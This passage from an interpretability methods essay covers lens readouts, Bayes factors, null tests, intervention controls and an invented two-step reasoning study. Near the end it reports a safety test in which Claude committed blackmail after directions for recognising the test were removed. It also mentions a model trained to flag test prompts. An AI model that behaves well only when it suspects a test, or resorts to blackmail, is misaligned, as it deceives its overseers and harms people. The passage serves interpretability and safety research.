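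2. Choose the words, layers, positions and thresholds in advance, using items that play no further part in the study. This guards against picking whichever cells happen to look best. For *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, the researchers read every model at two-thirds of its depth, such as layer 40 of 60 or layer 42 of 64.
3. Build matched items on which the rivals predict different readouts. This guards against counting a result as support for one explanation when all of them predict it.
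4. Measure how often the signature appears with the process and without it. This guards against relying on a high hit rate alone.
5. Run null tests, by shuffling the labels, searching for words from other prompts and applying the lens to a network with random weights. These guard against chance matches and patterns that come from the decoder.
6. Repeat the measurement with another lens, to guard against a distortion that affects only one of them.
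7. Intervene on the decoded information, to guard against mistaking a by-product for a step in the calculation.
8. Test new items and another model, to guard against a result that holds only for the original questions or the original model.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) followed several of these steps. It studied AI agents that give up their answer when other agents disagree, and used lenses to check whether the intermediate fact behind the original answer was still present. It registered the layers in advance and counted a hit when the name of the intermediate entity reached the top 100 tokens. It then subtracted the hit rate for a control entity, to remove hits that any similar name would have produced, and excluded tokens shared by two entities in the same question. The ready-made lens for Gemma came from the base model, so the study fitted a new one to the version it tested. These controls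 suit a claim about content, such as that the agents still represent their original premise. A claim about how the agents reached their new answer would also need cases with and without the proposed process.

### Where known cases can come from

Measuring both rates requires cases in which the researcher knows, without using a lens, whether the process took place. One way to get them is with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know exactly which algorithm each transformer runs. They could write two programs that give the same answers, one that computes an intermediate result and one that looks up the answer in a single table, then count how often the signature appears in each transformer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that Tracr's transformers have unrealistic weights. InterpBench,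 a benchmark developed after Tracr, contains retrained versions that run the same algorithms with more natural-looking weights and activations.

The rates from such networks may still not apply to a large model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that large models store a concept along a consistent direction because many parts of the model write and read it. A result that only one part reads might not use the shared direction. In a network built for one task, most intermediate results probably have a single reader, so a lens might miss nearly all of them and seem much less sensitive than it is on a large model. The same concern applies to small networks whose algorithms researchers worked out after training, such as the modular addition networks.

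Toy networks also don't process natural language. To narrow this gap, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained 35 models on ordinary text, with an architecture meant to make individual units interpretable. These models can help test whether a method finds the right concepts. But knowing what each unit represents does not show which type of reasoning produced a given answer.

Researchers can instead train a large model to use a particular strategy, much as Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen to mark prompts it classified as tests. But the training may change more than the strategy. Nanda thinks it can keep the trained topic active in a model all the time, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. Suppose that, in an ordinary model, a signature appears in 80% of runs with a process and 10% of runs without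 it, which gives a Bayes factor of 8. If training raises these rates to 90% and 60%, the factor falls to 1.5.

A task that seems to require a particular reasoning process may be solvable another way. A model can't have memorized the answer to every long sum, for instance, but ruling out recall does not rule out every other method. A model could solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by first calculating 21, or it could add 8 + 34 + 7. Interventions showed that Opus 4.5 used 21, which the task alone could not have established.

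Such tasks also give only the hit rate. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires questions that the model can answer without the process. Those are often easier, so the two groups may differ in difficulty as well as in reasoning. The hit rate may also apply only to similar questions. GPT-4o combined facts far more successfully when the intermediate answer was a country than when it was a year, and a lens's hit rate could vary just as much.

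### Why agreement between lenses is weak confirmation

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end with the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix. A token whose row in that matrix has an unusually large norm will therefore tend to get extreme scores under all three, and none of them has an entry for a concept without its own token.

Some agreement between lenses follows from their definitions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens are identical at the last layer, because the Jacobian lens's matrix J is the identity there. Yan and colleagues showed that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the model's later states, so a regression-based lens is not fully independent of the Jacobian lens either.

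*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) contains data on how much the results of two lenses overlap. The researchers searched the activations of the model Minerva-7B for the true answer in 29 cases where it had stated a falsehood. The Jacobian lens found the answer in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21, none of which were among the four that the Jacobian lens missed. If the two lenses' results were independent, we would expect the logit lens to find the answer in about three of those four cases, and the chance of it finding none would be only 0.3%. However, the model may not have represented the truth in those cases, so the overlap does not prove that the lenses share errors.

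A more independent check avoids the unembedding matrix. Gurnee and colleagues did this in the arithmetic experiment, where they computed directions by averaging activations. But an independent check can still provide only weak evidence. In the Minerva study, a linear probe found the truth in 14 of the 29 cases but also gave false positives on 5 of 20 control items, so its Bayes factor was only about 1.9.

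Disagreement between lenses can be more useful than agreement, because it warns the researcher that the pattern depends on the decoder.

### Interventions that use an idle route

Changing an activation can show that a decoded concept affects the answer, but the change itself may create the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a tiny network. It takes a number x, stores it as the activation (x, 0, x), and calculates its output from the three entries:

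output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x, which reaches it through the third entry. The first entry varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

The activation is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in the other run's value along the direction (1, 1, 0), leaving everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference between the runs in the first entry moves the second entry away from 0, which never happens in a normal run. The result therefore doesn't show that this direction carries the input, although it looks as if it does.

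Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the correct next word is "Mary". They trained a direction inside one layer to make the model prefer "John" to "Mary". The table shows how much different edits reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

| What the researchers copied from the other sentence | Learned direction in an MLP layer | Learned direction in the residual stream |
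|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Only the learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction, without the part that cannot affect later calculations | 14% | 128% |

An MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. Copying one direction within its activation greatly weakened the correct answer, even though copying the whole activation slightly strengthened it. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion. They regard the residual-stream direction as faithful, partly because its effect survived the removal in the last row.

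In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and treat such effects as discoveries about how networks represent information. They argue that the removal test would also rule out directions that are plainly faithful. When they apply the test to the third entry in the tiny network, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

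This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the formula for copying along a direction requires, gives an output of 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so we can't use the tiny network to tell whether the test works. In the GPT-2 layer, up to 768 independent directions can affect later calculations, which leaves more for the test to distinguish.

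Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the top word by itself. The low figure is evidence against the claim that this direction controls the answer, but it does not explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole activation had almost none. Wu's coauthor Geiger is also an author of the conference version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published.

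### Comparing an edit with the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing the effect of copying one direction from another run with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. The whole activation's effect is the reference because copying it involves no training. This check does not depend on the word "illusion". If the effects are small enough to add up, one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only when the other directions have the opposite effect. For example, if copying the whole activation raises a score by 2 and copying one direction raises it by 5, copying the other directions must lower it by 3.

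In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review. A learned direction at the word "cherished" moved the model's judgment 86% as far as replacing the entire review did. Copying the whole activation at that word moved it only 10% as far. Across six small models, copying the whole activation had no clear effect at 4,630 places. A learned direction had a clear effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the difference largely to the training objective, which favors directions that change the output as much as possible. Most of the difference disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation.

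In the tiny network, this comparison would miss the illusory edit, because that edit and copying the whole activation both produce 5. The comparison would also flag the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. It measures how much of an effect the model itself produces at that location, but does not show whether the direction represents the concept.

Researchers do not train Jacobian lens directions to change the answers to the test questions, so swapping these directions is less likely to act through a pathway the model does not normally use. Checking for this still takes little compute. If swapping "spider" for "ant" changes "8" to "6" at some layer, copying the whole activation at that layer from a prompt about ants should also push the answer toward "6". If copying the activation has no effect, the swap may have used such a pathway.

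### Redundant routes and unspoken words

An edit can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses the information it removes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which researchers remove an important component but other routes produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model both looks up how many legs a spider has and remembers the answer to the whole question. It will still answer "8" from memory if "spider" is removed, or through the lookup if the memory is removed. A researcher who tries only one removal at a time will conclude that neither route matters.

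Replacing "spider" with "ant" is more informative than removing it, because the lookup then produces "6" while the memory still produces "8". The researcher should compare the scores for "6" and "8" as well as check the top answer, because a rise in the score for "6" can reveal the lookup even if "8" remains the top answer. This won't work if the second route starts only when the first one fails.

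Nanda raises a different objection to experiments in which a model writes a long response. In one safety test, Claude had an opportunity to commit blackmail, and the readouts contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the corresponding directions, the model showed harmful behaviour that it had not otherwise shown. They took this as evidence that recognizing the test had restrained the model. But the edit may just have made the model less likely to write that the scenario was fake, and writing this makes a model more likely to behave well afterwards.

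Researchers could check this by blocking those words from the output while leaving the activations alone. If blackmail became as common as it did with the edited activations, the effect would come from the missing words. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never committed blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test. The objection is weak in the spider example, where the model writes a single token and "spider" is not a plausible answer.

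### Comparisons for an intervention

Each of these comparisons helps to rule out a different explanation for a successful edit.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Edit a random direction by the same amount | Any disturbance would have changed the answer |
| Copy the whole activation from another prompt | The edit used a route that is normally idle |
| Swap the answer instead, at the same layers | The directions for "spider" and "8" overlap |
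| Make the same edit on a task that does not depend on the concept | The edit changes the model's behaviour in general |
| Block the word from the output without an edit | The edit only changed which words the model wrote |

Random directions can be an unfair comparison. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) explains that a completely random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the ways in which activations normally vary, so it may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. The researchers therefore added a control that made edits of the same size using 20 other directions from the same learned dictionary. The equivalent control for a lens uses the directions for 20 unrelated words.

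The size of the random effect matters too. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning, rejects any state in which random edits move the output substantially, even if the targeted edit moves it much further. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe could read the signal, but editing along its direction did not change the model's behaviour, and neither did editing along random directions.

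### An invented study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model answers a question by combining two facts or by recalling a memorized answer. They invent several hundred people and clubs, then train the model on sentences about them. The questions all have the same form as "The club that Velda belongs to meets in".

For the combination items, the training text says that Velda belongs to the Falcon club and that the Falcon club meets in Lisbon, but never mentions Velda together with Lisbon. For the recall items, it says that Tomas belongs to the Anchor club and that "the club that Tomas belongs to" meets in Oslo, but never says where the Anchor club meets. The researchers confirm that the model cannot answer when asked only where the Anchor club meets. They keep 100 items of each type that the model answers correctly.

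Both types of item are related to the club, so association could make its name appear in either, but only the combination items require the name. The researchers use 40 other items to choose five layers and define the signature. The signature is present if, at the end of the question, the club's name reaches the top ten of the Jacobian lens in one of these layers before the city's name does. The researchers then count how often the signature appears.

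| Type of item | Signature | No signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Recall | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The Bayes factor is 0.72/0.18, or 4.0. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√(1/72 − 1/100 + 1/18 − 1/100) = 0.22

The 95% interval around 4.0 is 2.6 to 6.2, calculated by going 1.96 standard errors either side of its logarithm and converting back. The calculation assumes the items are independent, so the researchers should not use the same club in several questions. With four times as many items and the same rates, the interval would narrow to 3.2 to 5.0.

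| Prior for combination | Posterior after seeing the signature | Range implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 22–41% |
| 50% | 80% | 72–86% |

The result passes three null tests. When the researchers search each table for a club from another item, they find it in only 4 of 200. None of 1,000 label shuffles produces a difference as large as the real one. In a version of the model with trained embeddings but random layers, the signature is equally rare in both groups.

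The logit lens shows the signature on 65 combination items and 16 recall items, which gives a Bayes factor of 4.1. If the two lenses were independent within each group, a signature under both would have a Bayes factor of about 16. But both lenses show it on 62 combination items and 14 recall items, so adding the second lens only raises the factor from 4.1 to 4.4.

The intervention adds much more evidence. On the 90 items with the signature, the researchers replace the club with another whose meeting place the model knows, using directions computed without a lens. The answer changes to the other club's city on 54 of the 72 combination items and 2 of the 18 recall items. The signature and a successful swap therefore occur together on 54% of all combination items and 2% of all recall items, which gives a combined Bayes factor of 27 and raises a prior of 10% to 75%. However, the false-alarm rate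 rests on only two items, so the 95% interval for the factor runs from about 7 to 108, and the corresponding posterior ranges from 43% to 92%.

The researchers also test 50 new items of each type. The signature appears on 34 combination items and 11 recall items, giving a Bayes factor of 3.1, which is consistent with the first result. Finally, they repeat the whole study on a second model, where the signature appears on 60 of 100 combination items and 40 of 100 recall items, giving a Bayes factor of only 1.5.

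The readouts support the claim that, on questions about newly learned facts, the first model shows the signature about four times as often when it combines two facts as when it recalls a memorized answer (95% interval 2.6 to 6.2). They do not support the claim that language models in general reason in two steps, because the second model gave a much weaker result. The rates also may not apply to the first model's answers about real people and places, because it learned those facts from far more text and the special training may have changed how it stores the invented facts.

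### Minimum evidence for each claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The lens ranks "Falcon" highly at this layer | The readout |
| The activation contains information about the club | More hits than for mismatched words and for a network with random layers, at positions chosen in advance |
| The signature is evidence of two-step reasoning | Rates with and without the process on matched items, and an interval for the Bayes factor that excludes 1 |
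| The model probably reasoned in two steps on this question | Rates from similar questions, a stated prior and a high posterior |
| The answer depends on the intermediate result | A successful swap, with the comparisons for an intervention |
| The model usually reasons in two steps on questions of this kind | Swaps on a representative sample, where changing the intermediate result works at earlier layers than changing the answer, and the same result on new items |
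| Language models usually reason in two steps on such questions | The same results in several models from different developers |
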